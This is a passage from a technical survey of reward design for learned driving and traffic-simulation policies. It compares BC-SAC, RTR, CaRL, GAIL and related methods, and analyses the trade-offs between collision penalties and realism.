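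Safer driving does not always reduce progress this much. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared cloned policies with reward-trained ones in the GPUDrive simulator, training the latter on up to 10,000 scenes. The reward-trained policies had much lower collision and off-road rates and also got closer to their destinations, eventually covering 99% of the distance. These results suggest that BC-SAC's loss of progress came at least partly from its particular reward, which gives no credit for moving.

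### How the parts of the reward mattered

In smaller experiments that used a tenth of the difficult training data, Lu and colleagues compared the distance-based rewards with a binary one that gives −1 for a collision or road departure and 0 otherwise. The distance-based rewards led to fewer failures. Reinforcement learning can use a binary reward, but it learns more from one that distinguishes a gap of 0.2 m from a gap of 0.8 m before any failure occurs.

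Small margins around vehicles and road edges also improved results, as did a balanced weighting of the two rewards. An intermediate imitation weight worked best, because the policy needs enough imitation to guide ordinary driving but not so much that the reward has little influence.

A 2024 follow-up from Waymo and the University of California, Los Angeles, gives exact figures for a similar trade-off. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving*, trained a model to drive every road user in a scene. They began with cloning and then fine-tuned the model in closed loop with the reward

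R = −(distance from the recorded position) − λ · (1 if the road user collides, otherwise 0)

Here λ multiplies the collision penalty. The imitation term is part of the reward, so it also applies in situations the model creates. The collision score below measures how well simulated collisions match recorded traffic, and higher is better.

| Training | Collision weight λ | Collision score | Average displacement error |
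|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | – | 0.544 | 6.33 m |
| Fine-tuned | 0 | 0.834 | 2.41 m |
| Fine-tuned | 2 | 0.863 | 2.44 m |
| Fine-tuned | 5 | 0.844 | 2.84 m |
| Fine-tuned | 10 | 0.831 | 3.06 m |

Most of the improvement came without the collision penalty. Closed-loop training on distance alone raised the score by 0.290, and adding the penalty at its best weight raised it by another 0.029. TrafficSim's ablation showed the same pattern.

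A weight of 10 gave a slightly worse collision score and a higher displacement error than no penalty. Peng and colleagues suspect this is because collisions are rare and provide a noisy signal, while the distance from the recording gives the model information at every step. Increasing the weight on a rare event can therefore overwhelm the signal that was preventing most collisions.

### Hit by cars that could not react

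To find out why runs failed, Lu and colleagues sorted 80 failures from difficult scenes into types, with 40 failures for each of the two methods.

| Type of failure | BC-SAC | Adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped an object while passing | 8 | 16 |
| Drove into another vehicle | 7 | 8 |
| Left the road | 2 | 8 |
| Ran a red light and collided | 1 | 2 |
| Entered another lane and collided | 7 | 0 |
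| Hit by a replayed road user after departing from the recording | 15 | 6 |

Clipping and leaving the road, which the reward penalises directly, made up a smaller share of BC-SAC's failures. It had more collisions after entering another lane, and the reward has no term for lanes. In the largest group of failures, a replayed vehicle hit the policy's car.

The policy's slower progress makes such collisions more likely. Suppose a human drives at 10 m/s with another car following 10 m behind at the same speed. If the policy covers 12.4% less ground at a steady pace, the replayed car hits it after about eight seconds. Lu and colleagues kept segments to ten seconds to limit this effect, and relied on imitation to keep the policy near the recording.

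If these collisions made up the same shares of failures in the hardest 1%, leaving them out would reduce BC-SAC's failure rate from 2.59% to about 1.6%, and the rate for adversarial imitation from 4.21% to about 3.6%. BC-SAC's advantage would be larger than in the published figures. But some of these collisions may still have been the policy's fault, because braking for no reason in fast traffic can cause the human driver behind to crash into the car.

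Replay affects training as well as testing. If the policy's car slows down and a replayed car hits it from behind, the policy gets a negative reward, even where a real driver would have braked. In traffic, this gives the policy a hidden incentive to keep pace with the recording. Simulated drivers who reacted would weaken that incentive, and a reward that gives no credit for progress might then produce an even slower policy.

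Two recent studies suggest that training with reactive traffic produces better driving policies. In *PerlAD* (2026), closed-loop performance improved notably as the share of training scenes with reactive road users grew. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) also found fewer collisions after reactive training in most settings, with a drop of more than 23% in the first second of driving in one case. The advantage shrank when the policy made a new plan every half second, perhaps because frequent replanning already corrects many mistakes.

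Reactive traffic can also raise the measured collision rate. *REINS* (2026) tested planners on motorway recordings, first with pure replay and then with nearby cars that switched to the IDM car-following formula once they interacted with the tested car. Its own planner's collision rate rose from 6.1% to 6.9%, and that of the strongest competitor from 12.8% to 15.4%. This fits *SimNet*'s finding that replay can also hide faults. Zhang and colleagues found that a more realistic learned traffic model does not necessarily react better when the tested car departs from the recording.

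Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls replay insufficient and reactive simulation essential for reinforcement learning. An earlier post, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), confirms that Waymo trains its driving system in simulation with rewards and penalties. A separate program on the car checks each planned path before the car follows it, so Waymo does not rely on the learned penalty alone. Neither post specifies the reward or reports an ablation, so they show that the approach is still in commercial use but not how much it contributes.

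### How rewards go wrong

A policy can optimise its reward well and still drive badly if the reward ranks outcomes in the wrong order. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined rewards from 19 publications and proposed eight checks for common faults. One check compares the total reward for a car that crashes halfway to its destination with the total for a car that never leaves its parking space. Of the nine rewards for which they could calculate both totals, seven scored the crash higher.

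A stricter check is to calculate how often a car can crash before it scores lower than a parked one. Suppose a reward gives 1 point per kilometre and subtracts 25 for a collision. A car that crashes once every 25 km scores 0, the same as a parked car, so any car that averages more than 25 km between crashes scores higher than one that stays parked. To require 100,000 km between crashes, the designer would have to raise the penalty to 100,000 points.

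None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. The strictest would accept about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre. (One of the nine was for a racing game, to which real safety standards do not apply.)

Designers have a practical reason to keep collision penalties low. An untrained policy crashes often, and if the penalty is severe, it may learn not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty gradually as the policy improves. Imitation learning can provide that starting policy.

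They also found that at least 13 of the 19 publications rewarded a manner of driving, such as staying in the centre of the lane, rather than a result. Such rewards can speed up learning but can also discourage good driving, for example when the car should move over to give a pedestrian room. All eight research groups that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy behaved well. Adjusting it this way can fit the reward to one algorithm and one test setting, with unknown effects elsewhere.

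Under BC-SAC's reward, a parked car scores higher than a crash if it is at least a metre from other vehicles and the road edge. But no trip can score above zero, so the parked car also scores at least as high as any successful trip. Because of the one-metre margins, the reward also depends on how close the car drives to other vehicles and the road edge. It has no terms for progress, lanes, traffic lights or comfort.

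Lu and colleagues cite this critique and argue that their reward can be simple because imitation teaches the rest of good driving. This is reasonable for familiar situations, and the gap between 71.1% and 87.6% progress shows that imitation compensates for the simple reward. The argument is weaker for unfamiliar situations, where the policy has few demonstrations to copy and relies mainly on the reward. Nothing explicit counters the incentive to stop in those situations, even though stopping is not always safe.

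### Rewards built around progress

By contrast, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained a policy without demonstrations, using a reward based on progress. They first showed how an established reward, which adds up points for good speed, position and direction, can encourage bad driving. It gave points for standing still at a red light, so some policies learned to wait through the green light and collect more points at the next red. With larger batches of experience, the policy learned not to drive at all on many routes, because a motionless car still earned points for its position and direction.

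Their replacement at each step is

r = (percentage of the route completed in this step) × (factors between 0 and 1) − T

When the policy commits a lesser violation such as speeding, the factors reduce its reward. A collision ends the run, so the policy loses the reward it could have earned on the rest of the route, and T subtracts 1 more point. Because a route is worth only 100 points, the policy cannot collect endless reward by waiting.

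With small batches, the established reward led to a driving score of 34 in the CARLA simulator, and the new reward to 21. With batches four times as large, the score fell to 2 with the established reward and rose to 38 with the new one. After 300 million training steps, a policy trained with the new reward scored 64. The simulator gave it exact information about its surroundings, so this result is evidence about the reward, not about driving from cameras. On nuPlan, the policy scored 91.3 in replayed traffic and 90.6 in reactive traffic, so its performance depended little on whether the other cars reacted to it.

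CaRL's reward nevertheless fails Knox and colleagues' crash test, because a crash halfway along the route earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a parked car earns 0. Jaeger and colleagues keep T small so that an inexperienced policy is not discouraged from setting off. A capable policy still has a strong reason to avoid crashing halfway, because it would lose the points for the rest of the route. But a policy cannot learn from this reward when driving is too dangerous to attempt, just as it cannot learn from BC-SAC's reward that a journey is worth making.

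Newer systems train by imitation first and with a reward afterwards. *CLEAR* (2026) pre-trains a driving model on about 3.1 million recorded samples, then fine-tunes it on 100 million simulated ones. Fine-tuning uses a route-completion reward, factors for lesser violations and a hard penalty that ends the run.

*AXE* (2026) freezes its original imitation policy during reward training, trains a small set of added parameters, and penalises the new policy for differing from the old one. Unlike BC-SAC's imitation term, this penalty applies in every situation the policy visits, although the frozen policy may be a poor guide in unfamiliar situations. AXE scores candidate paths on collisions, staying on the road, progress and imitation, but not on comfort, so its driving can be less smooth than a human's. Its planner labels also omit traffic light states, and according to the paper, the car can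 drive through a red light.

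## RTR: imitation under a limit on infractions, and its price

A designer can set a limit on infractions instead of weighing them against imitation error. The policy must then drive as much like a person as it can without ever colliding or leaving the road. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2023) started from such a limit in *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop*. They built their system, RTR (Reinforcing Traffic Rules), at the self-driving company Waabi. It controls all the cars in simulated motorway traffic except those that follow a script. Two of the team had worked on TrafficSim, and RTR keeps that system's closed-loop imitation but replaces the smooth overlap penalty with a reward.

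### From a limit to a weight

On paper, RTR solves this problem:

minimise KL(policy's runs ‖ human runs), subject to expected infractions = 0

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here it is the average of log(P_π/P_E) over the policy's runs, where P_π is the probability of a run under the policy and P_E is its probability under human driving. It is zero if the two distributions match, and large if the policy often does things that people rarely do.

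A Lagrangian turns the limit into part of the objective by means of a multiplier, λ. If C is the number of infractions in a run,

L(π, λ) = average of (log P_π − log P_E) + λ · average of C

= average of (−log P_E + λ · C) − H(π)

where H, the entropy, is larger for a policy whose runs vary more. (One line of the paper's own derivation has the wrong sign and would reward infractions, but the next line corrects it.) An exact solution needs two searches at once, with the policy minimising L while λ maximises it. As long as the policy commits infractions, raising λ raises L, so λ keeps growing until the infractions stop.

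Zhang and colleagues set λ by hand instead of searching for it, using 5 in the main experiments, and acknowledge that this turns the constraint into a penalty. They replace −log P_E with the distance between simulated and recorded positions, because nobody can calculate how likely a human is to produce a given run. They also drop H, which made no useful difference in their experiments. The result is the ordinary weighted sum L_imit + λP, which doesn't guarantee zero infractions.

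With these simplifications, the imitation term also measures fidelity instead of realism, because its distance compares each simulated run with one recording. Without the entropy term, nothing rewards the policy for reproducing the variety of human driving.

A car gets a penalty of −1, and the run ends, if its box overlaps another car's box or it leaves the road. Otherwise it gets 0. As the paper describes the check, a car has left the road only when no part of its box touches the road, so a car 2 m wide can drive parallel to the edge with its centre almost a metre outside.

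Because this reward is not differentiable, RTR learns from it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Each car learns from its own reward, because a single total for the scene would make it hard to tell which of up to 50 drivers had caused a crash. A single total also gave worse results in the team's comparison. The imitation loss is differentiable, and its gradient passes back through the simulated motion of the cars, as in TrafficSim.

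### When the limit changes the answer

If human drivers never commit infractions, a policy that matches them perfectly doesn't either, so the limit leaves the ideal solution unchanged. Zhang and colleagues argue that the limit can still help by providing an additional learning signal. If human drivers sometimes commit infractions, the limit conflicts with the data and takes priority over it.

The Lagrangian shows how far. For a fixed λ, and a policy flexible enough to produce any mix of runs, the best solution is

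P_π(run) ∝ P_E(run) · e^(−λC)

Each run with an infraction becomes less likely by a factor of e^λ, and the probability it loses goes to the other runs in proportion to their original probabilities. Suppose 60% of drivers pass a parked car wide, 39% pass it close and 1% scrape it. With λ = 1, the policy scrapes it 0.37% of the time. With λ = 5, it does so about once in 15,000 passes. A strict limit removes the scrapes and leaves 60.6% wide passes and 39.4% close ones. If no driver ever scrapes the car, every value of λ gives the same policy as pure imitation.

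This also shows why no finite weight can enforce a limit of exactly zero when the demonstrators commit infractions. Cutting the scrapes from 1% to 0.1% takes λ = 2.3, and cutting them further takes an ever larger λ. In the recorded traffic used for TrafficSim, the rate of rule violations was 1.26%, although that measure covered different rules from RTR's.

The penalty helps even though the ideal solution is the same without it, partly because a trained policy never reaches that ideal and the penalty affects which errors remain. The penalty also restores some of the information lost when a distance replaces the divergence. If people never scrape the parked car, the true divergence is infinite for a policy that sometimes does, but the distance ignores the direction of an error.

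A small experiment shows a constraint overruling flawed data. Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026), in *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, simulated a car on an oval track where a pedestrian sometimes steps onto a crossing. The program that served as the expert braked with varying strength, and it hit the pedestrian in 18% of runs. They trained a policy to imitate it under two constraints:

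- When a pedestrian is visible, brake at v²/(2d) or harder, where v is the car's speed and d the free distance.
- Keep total acceleration, including braking and cornering, below a maximum.

The constraints can conflict. At 10 m/s with 8 m of free distance, the car has to brake at 6.25 m/s², which may exceed the acceleration limit. When the researchers kept only that limit, the policy hit the pedestrian in 31% of runs, more often than the expert. When both constraints had equal priority, the rate was 14%. When the braking rule took priority and the acceleration limit was exceeded only as much as necessary, there were no collisions.

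RTR's limit could be impossible to meet too, for example if a scripted car cuts in so late that no manoeuvre avoids a crash. An exact search would then keep raising λ indefinitely, and the imitation loss would count for less and less. A fixed weight prevents this, but it allows some crashes that the policy could have avoided.

### Scenes that nobody drove

Zhang and colleagues had only 465 recorded motorway scenes for training, each 20 seconds long, which is about two and a half hours of traffic in total. Most of it was uneventful, so they added simulated emergencies, which they call long-tail scenarios because such events are rare.

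Safety engineers designed 25 families of scenarios, such as a sudden cut-in, hard braking or a forced merge. In each, a scripted car called the hero causes the situation, and RTR controls the other cars. A program then varied the location, the starting positions, and the hero's aggressiveness and timing. This produced 333 scenarios, 167 for training and 166 for testing.

No human drove in these scenes, so there is no recording to imitate, and the policy can learn from them only through the penalty. The penalty doesn't measure how humanlike a response is, so stopping abruptly might avoid it as well as a gentle lane change would. Any humanlike behaviour has to carry over from the recorded scenes, which train the same network.

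### What safety cost in fidelity

To measure the trade-off, the researchers varied λ and the share of training that started from long-tail scenarios. Final displacement error is the distance between a car's simulated and recorded positions after five seconds.

| Weight λ | Long-tail share | Collisions, recorded scenes | Final displacement error | Collisions, long-tail scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
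| 0 | 0 | 0.89 ± 0.39% | 4.50 ± 0.24 m | 12.13 ± 2.44% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.38 ± 0.20% | 5.50 ± 0.24 m | 3.61 ± 1.35% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.38 ± 0.20% | 5.16 ± 0.28 m | 3.61 ± 1.35% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.52 ± 0.17% | 5.10 ± 0.20 m | 3.82 ± 1.12% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.35 ± 0.18% | 5.20 ± 0.21 m | 4.12 ± 0.90% |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.56 ± 0.21% | 6.10 ± 0.23 m | 3.51 ± 1.32% |

Collisions fell from 0.89% to 0.38% in recorded scenes and from 12.13% to 3.61% in long-tail scenes when training changed from pure imitation to a weight of 5 with half the training on long-tail scenarios. Final displacement error rose from 4.50 m to 5.16 m, an apparent trade-off of 0.66 m.

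The real increase in displacement error from reducing infractions is probably much smaller, because the 4.50 m appears to be a copying mistake. The paper's detailed results give 4.50 m for behaviour cloning and 4.98 m for closed-loop imitation. They also give closed-loop imitation an average error of 4.75 m along the direction of travel alone. Total displacement can't be smaller than one of its components, so 4.50 m can't be right for this policy. Measured from 4.98 m, the increase is 0.18 m, which is less than the margin of error on either figure.

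The error margins come from resampling the test scenes, so they reflect the choice of scenes but not the variation between training runs. The fall in long-tail collisions is convincing, at about three times the combined margin. The fall in collisions in recorded scenes is only slightly larger than its combined margin. Off-road driving gives better evidence that the penalty helped in ordinary traffic, since it fell from 2.48 ± 0.36% to 0.20 ± 0.10%.

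Another ablation measures the effects of the penalty and the scripted scenarios separately. Training with the penalty on recorded scenes alone reduced collisions in those scenes to 0.38% and road departures to 0.49%, but increased displacement error by 7 cm. Long-tail collisions fell only to 9.60%. Adding the scripted scenarios reduced them to 3.61% and increased displacement error by another 11 cm. About 70% of the improvement in emergencies therefore came from training on the scripted scenarios. Repeating the recorded scenes in which the imitation policy had failed, instead of adding scripted ones, left long-tail collisions at 9.04%.

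RTR was less realistic than imitation on one measure. The researchers compared histograms of simulated and human driving using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical histograms and 0.69 for histograms with no overlap. The divergence for acceleration was 0.15 with imitation and 0.16 with RTR, and for distance to the car ahead it was 0.07 with both. A third measure worsened from 0.23 to 0.33. It is labelled as speed in one table and as position within the lane in another, and the charts match the second label. Zhang and colleagues conclude that RTR closely matches imitation in realism, which is true for speed and acceleration but apparently not for position within the lane.

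### Reading the Pareto frontier

A policy is on the Pareto frontier if no other policy improves on one measure without doing worse on another. Zhang and colleagues trained five other policies with the same network design, and their results trace out a frontier between fidelity and safety in emergencies:

| Method | Final displacement error | Collisions, long-tail scenes | Collisions, recorded scenes |
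|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 4.50 ± 0.24 m | 17.00 ± 2.91% | 22.13 ± 1.32% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.98 ± 0.23 m | 12.13 ± 2.44% | 0.89 ± 0.39% |
| Reward with a speed bonus | 21.29 ± 1.13 m | 6.95 ± 1.81% | 1.50 ± 0.36% |
| Cloning plus reward | 47.30 ± 0.49 m | 4.46 ± 1.31% | 3.08 ± 0.49% |
| Reward alone | 56.92 ± 0.87 m | 4.26 ± 1.30% | 0.23 ± 0.17% |
| RTR | 5.16 ± 0.28 m | 3.61 ± 1.35% | 0.38 ± 0.20% |

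Without RTR, all five policies are on the frontier for the first two measures, because each step down the table lowers collisions and raises displacement error. RTR pushes the three policies that use a reward off the frontier, since it has fewer long-tail collisions and a much lower displacement error. The two imitation policies stay on the frontier because they are slightly closer to the recordings than RTR.

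A policy can be on the frontier and still drive badly. Behaviour cloning is on the frontier because it has the lowest displacement error in the table, yet 59% of its cars left the road.

RTR's long-tail collision rate is 0.65 points lower than that of training on the reward alone, but each figure has a margin of about 1.3 points, so it is unclear which is safer. RTR reaches about the same collision rate with a tenth of the displacement error. In recorded scenes, training on the reward alone had the lower collision rate, again by less than the margin.

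In the RTR settings, raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced displacement error from 5.50 m to 5.10 m and very slightly increased collisions, although one would expect a heavier penalty to improve safety and reduce fidelity. Perhaps the policy already avoided most of the avoidable collisions at a weight of 1, and the remaining variation is noise. The share of long-tail training had a more visible effect: raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 increased displacement error from 5.20 m to 6.10 m, while the drop in long-tail collisions was within the margin. The designer's main control over fidelity here was the choice of training scenes, which a formula with a single weight leaves out.

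Zhang and colleagues also tested RTR on 84 scenarios with new road layouts, from 11 families it had not trained on. In one, the hero comes to a complete stop on the motorway. RTR collided in 5.0 ± 1.4% of cases and closed-loop imitation in 11.8 ± 2.1%, a reduction of 58%. This is smaller than the 70% reduction in familiar families but still substantial, so the policy had learned more than how to handle particular scripts. But engineers designed both sets, and real traffic can produce emergencies that fit none of their families.

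### Avoiding infractions by braking

The policy trained on the reward alone was nearly free of infractions in recorded scenes, but it was useless as a model of human drivers. Its cars braked far more than people do, so after five seconds they were on average 57 m from their recorded positions, almost entirely along the direction of travel. A car that brakes steadily at 4.6 m/s² falls that far behind in five seconds.

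A bonus for driving near the speed limit reduced the gap to 21 m but raised collisions in recorded scenes from 0.23% to 1.50%. Adding behaviour cloning to the reward, as BC-SAC does, left the gap at 47 m. The researchers attribute this to the fact that cloning gives no training signal outside the recorded situations, where the car can avoid the penalty just by braking. RTR's imitation loss still compares the car with the recording in those situations.

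That comparison becomes less meaningful as the simulated traffic diverges from the recording, so the researchers also tried penalizing differences from a frozen imitation policy, as *AXE* later did. Displacement error was 15 m or 26 m, depending on how they added this penalty, and long-tail collisions were about 5%. They suspect that the frozen policy's mistakes did more harm than the crudeness of measuring distance to a recording.

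Later traffic models have still used a frozen reference. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses a fixed, hand-set weight on the term that keeps the model close to the reference. According to the paper, the model loses what it learned from human driving if the weight is too small, and if it is too large, the model stays so close to the reference that it does too little to avoid collisions and road departures.

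### A prediction model as a test of realism

A simulator can score well on a few histograms and still be unrealistic in ways they don't measure, so Zhang and colleagues also tested realism indirectly. They had each policy simulate traffic from the same 589 starting scenes, trained a separate model on that traffic to predict cars' movements, and tested its predictions on 118 real scenes. If the simulated drivers behave strangely, the model trained on them should predict real traffic less accurately.

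The prediction model had the lowest final displacement error when trained on RTR's traffic, at 1.58 ± 0.05 m, compared with 1.75 ± 0.06 m for closed-loop imitation and 2.44 ± 0.05 m for cloning. When trained on traffic from the reward-trained policies, it learned to predict that cars would slow down for no reason, and its error ranged from 6.66 m to 15.42 m.

This is good evidence that RTR's small loss of fidelity did not make its traffic less useful, since the test measures performance on real cars and RTR was never trained for it. But the test did not include a prediction model trained on the same amount of real traffic, so it is unclear how much room for improvement remains. The real scenes were also ordinary motorway traffic, so the test does not show whether RTR responds to emergencies as people do.

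### The Bosch study

A year later, Bitzer, Cimurs and colleagues at Bosch (2024) reached the more pessimistic conclusion that a reinforcement signal can "destroy realism". Their paper, *Analyzing Closed-loop Training Techniques for Realistic Traffic Agent Models*, compared training methods on exiD, a collection of drone recordings from German motorway entries and exits. The table below shows the results when the policy controlled all the cars, about 26 per scene. The last column is the Jensen–Shannon divergence for acceleration, multiplied by 100.

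| Training | Collisions | Frames off the road | Average displacement error | Acceleration deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop imitation | 0.51 ± 0.11% | 0.68 ± 0.31% | 1.25 ± 0.13 m | 1.05 ± 0.38 |
| The same plus collision loss | 0.39 ± 0.42% | 2.52 ± 1.15% | 3.57 ± 3.31 m | 2.5 ± 1.7 |
| Closed-loop and adversarial imitation | 0.39 ± 0.06% | 0.59 ± 0.35% | 0.93 ± 0.03 m | 0.86 ± 0.15 |
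| The same plus collision loss | 0.17 ± 0.09% | 2.28 ± 0.84% | 1.47 ± 0.09 m | 2.35 ± 0.48 |

The spread in the second row is so large that a single failed training run could explain most of the poor averages. Four runs with a displacement error near 2 m and one near 10 m would give about the same average and spread. The last two rows are more reliable. There the collision loss more than halved collisions, but it also raised average displacement error by 58%, far beyond the spread across five training runs, and made acceleration clearly less human.

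A difference in the penalties may help explain why the penalty did so much more harm here than in RTR. Bitzer and colleagues used TrafficSim's five-circle overlap loss, which they call a reinforcement signal, and their training involved no trial-and-error reward. The loss covered only collisions, so a car could avoid one by leaving the road, and time off the road roughly quadrupled in both comparisons. RTR also penalised road departures, and they fell.

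When Bitzer and colleagues added the collision loss, they also changed the imitation loss, a difference reported only in the appendix. The weight on sideways errors was 65.2 in plain closed-loop imitation and 2.8 with the collision loss, about 23 times lower, while the weight on lengthwise errors hardly changed. Cars penalized less for sideways errors will leave their lanes more often, with or without a collision penalty. The study's results support this, because a version of closed-loop imitation that weighted both directions equally, with no collision loss, spent 3.05% of frames off the road.

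RTR's settings came from a search on validation data, so the collision loss may have worked only when sideways position was constrained less tightly. If so, the lost fidelity is still part of the trade-off for avoiding collisions, but the table can't show how much of it the penalty caused directly.

The data and measures also differ, so the absolute figures are not comparable. Bitzer and colleagues had far more recorded traffic but no scripted emergencies, where RTR gained most. They averaged displacement over five seconds, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured it at the end. For off-road driving, they counted frames rather than cars, as Zhang and colleagues had done. The Bosch study has the advantage of repeating its training with five random seeds, so its margins include random variation between training runs.

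The results also depended on the traffic used in training. When the policy learned to control one car among replayed ones, adding the collision loss to closed-loop imitation reduced collisions from 0.63% to 0.39% and time off the road from 1.46% to 0.75%, but made acceleration less human. With adversarial imitation added, the same loss raised collisions from 0.65% to 1.28%. The two studies suggest that a penalty can have few side effects if it covers the obvious ways of evading it and leaves the imitation loss intact, but those effects have to be measured for each system.

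### Weights that adjust during training

RTR sets the weight λ by hand. Training might be able to find λ instead, but this is awkward when the limit is exactly zero. The usual method raises λ while the policy commits more infractions than the limit allows and lowers it while the policy commits fewer. No policy can commit fewer than zero infractions, so λ could rise but never fall.

A limit with some tolerance avoids this. *Large Language Model guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Decision Making* (2024) trains a driving policy to maximise reward while keeping its difference c from an expert policy below a tolerance ε. The objective is the reward plus λ(ε − c), and training alternates between improving the policy and updating λ. The weight λ rises when c exceeds ε and falls when c is well below ε, so that the reward then has more influence.

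In robotics, *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) uses a network to set the multiplier on imitation. Early in training, when the policy was very different from the demonstrated behaviour, the multiplier rose above 1 and imitation dominated. It later settled at about 0.3, reducing the influence of imitation in a way that a fixed weight cannot.

Both methods optimise the reward and constrain imitation, the reverse of RTR. *Behavior-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Credit Assignment for High-Performance Control* (2026) does the same for racing, where the policy minimises lap time while keeping a set level of similarity to human driving. Policies trained instead on a sum of the two goals became faster but less human-like as training went on. Constraining imitation suits racing, where there is a clear goal besides imitation. A simulated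 driver is only meant to resemble a person, so it makes more sense to optimise resemblance and limit infractions.

*Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) adds an adaptive term to a learned reward for realistic driving. The learned reward tends to be negative at every step, so if a run ends at a collision, a policy can gain by crashing early. At −0.1 per step, for example, crashing now avoids the 4 points that 40 more steps of driving would lose. The added term is an offset that adjusts during training to keep the average reward steady, so that the incentive to survive no longer depends on how low the learned reward is. RTR also ends runs at an infraction but does not have this problem, because it does not penalize ordinary driving.

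Other recent work changes the constraint or the way training enforces it. Like RTR, *DexDICE* (2026) combines imitation with a constraint that the expected cost be zero, but it doesn't need a written definition of unsafe behaviour. It uses two sets of demonstrations, one skilled but possibly unsafe and one safe but possibly clumsy. The policy imitates the skilled set while staying within the situations and actions found in the safe set. For traffic, developers would need to find recordings without infractions instead of defining infractions.

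*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) alternates one training step to improve imitation with several that move the policy's actions towards the nearest safe ones, instead of adding the two losses together. In simulated racing, this cut the share of runs that broke a constraint from 15% for plain imitation to 1%, without slowing lap times. The rate for a weighted penalty at its best setting was about six times as high. The method still has a weight, but lap time depended on it less than with the weighted penalty.

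The improvement required extra computation, and the racing task did not meet the conditions of the paper's mathematical guarantee. Cao and Borrelli attribute the gain to the data the policy collected during training. Their method also needs a program to find the nearest safe action in each situation. This is feasible for one car on a known track, but on RTR's motorway, with up to 50 cars, an action's safety depends on what the other drivers do next.

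## Learned judges of realism and the Waymo simulation benchmark

RTR's imitation loss measures how far the simulated traffic is from the recording, and it becomes less useful as that distance grows. Adversarial imitation, which BC-SAC was compared against, replaces this distance with the score of a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell simulated driving from human driving. The score acts as a learned penalty for implausible behaviour.

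### Training against a discriminator

The best-known version is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, derive it for driving. Training repeats three steps:

1. The policy drives in a simulator, and a program records each situation together with the policy's action.
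2. The discriminator trains on these records and on human ones. For each record it outputs D, its estimate of the probability that a human was driving.
3. The policy receives a reward for each action, commonly −ln(1 − D), and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to collect more of it.

Suppose the discriminator trains on equal amounts of human and simulated driving. If an action is equally common in both, the best estimate is D = 0.5 and the reward is 0.69. If the policy takes the action ten times as often as people do, D falls to 1/11 and the reward to 0.10. If people take it ten times as often as the policy does, the reward is 2.4. The policy can therefore increase its reward by shifting towards actions that people take more often than it does. Once the simulated driving matches the human driving, D is 0.5 for every action.

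Matching the recordings exactly would require a separate condition for every combination of situation and action. Bhattacharyya and colleagues explain that this is unworkable, partly because a limited set of recordings lacks many combinations, and the conditions would forbid all of them. A discriminator can instead give similar scores to similar driving, even in situations missing from the recordings.

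GAIL was tested on 45 minutes of traffic from a 640 m stretch of Highway 101 in Los Angeles. Cloned policies stayed close to the human drivers for short periods, but their errors accumulated. Apart from a rule-based model, only the GAIL policies stayed on the road for long stretches. One GAIL policy also matched human rates of unwanted behaviour better than the cloned policies did, except that it braked hard too rarely.

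### Why a slight collision barely registers

This method has no rule that treats a collision as worse than any other unrealistic behaviour. Suppose one simulated moment in a thousand shows a slight collision, and the rest are indistinguishable from human driving. A discriminator that misses the collisions gives every moment a score of 0.5. Learning to recognise them perfectly would reduce its average training loss by only 0.05%, because half its examples are human driving and collisions make up just one in two thousand of the total.

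The policy's incentive is also limited. The reward −ln(1 − D) is never negative, so the lowest reward a decision can receive is zero. If a run has 16 decisions and the discriminator scores one of them as certainly not human, the policy loses at most 0.69 of about 11 points. A serious crash usually reduces the reward further because the moments after it also look implausible, but a graze may not.

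Slight collisions are also hard to recognise. Two cars that overlap by 2 cm look almost the same as two cars with a gap of 2 cm, and *TrafficSim* notes that labelled boxes sometimes overlap even in human recordings. *DecompGAIL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of this difficulty. When the researchers forced their discriminator's score to change smoothly with its input, a common way to stabilise training, the simulated traffic matched human traffic less well on collisions and road departures. The paper explains that recognising these events requires a sharp boundary between contact and no contact. In the BC-SAC study, too, clipping objects made up a larger share of failures with adversarial imitation than with an explicit collision reward.

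### Adding hand-written penalties

A policy that learns to drive one car among replayed ones can fail when it controls many cars at once, because one car's small error disturbs its neighbours. In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation*, Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2018) therefore trained many cars together with a shared policy, a method called PS-GAIL. The resulting traffic was more stable, but the cars still collided, left the road and braked hard too often.

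A year later the group added penalties for these three events to the discriminator's reward. Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior*, call the result reward-augmented imitation learning, or RAIL. In the binary variant, a designer chooses a number R and subtracts:

- R if the car touches another vehicle;
- R if it is at least 0.1 m past the road edge;
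- R/2 if it brakes at 3 m/s² or harder.

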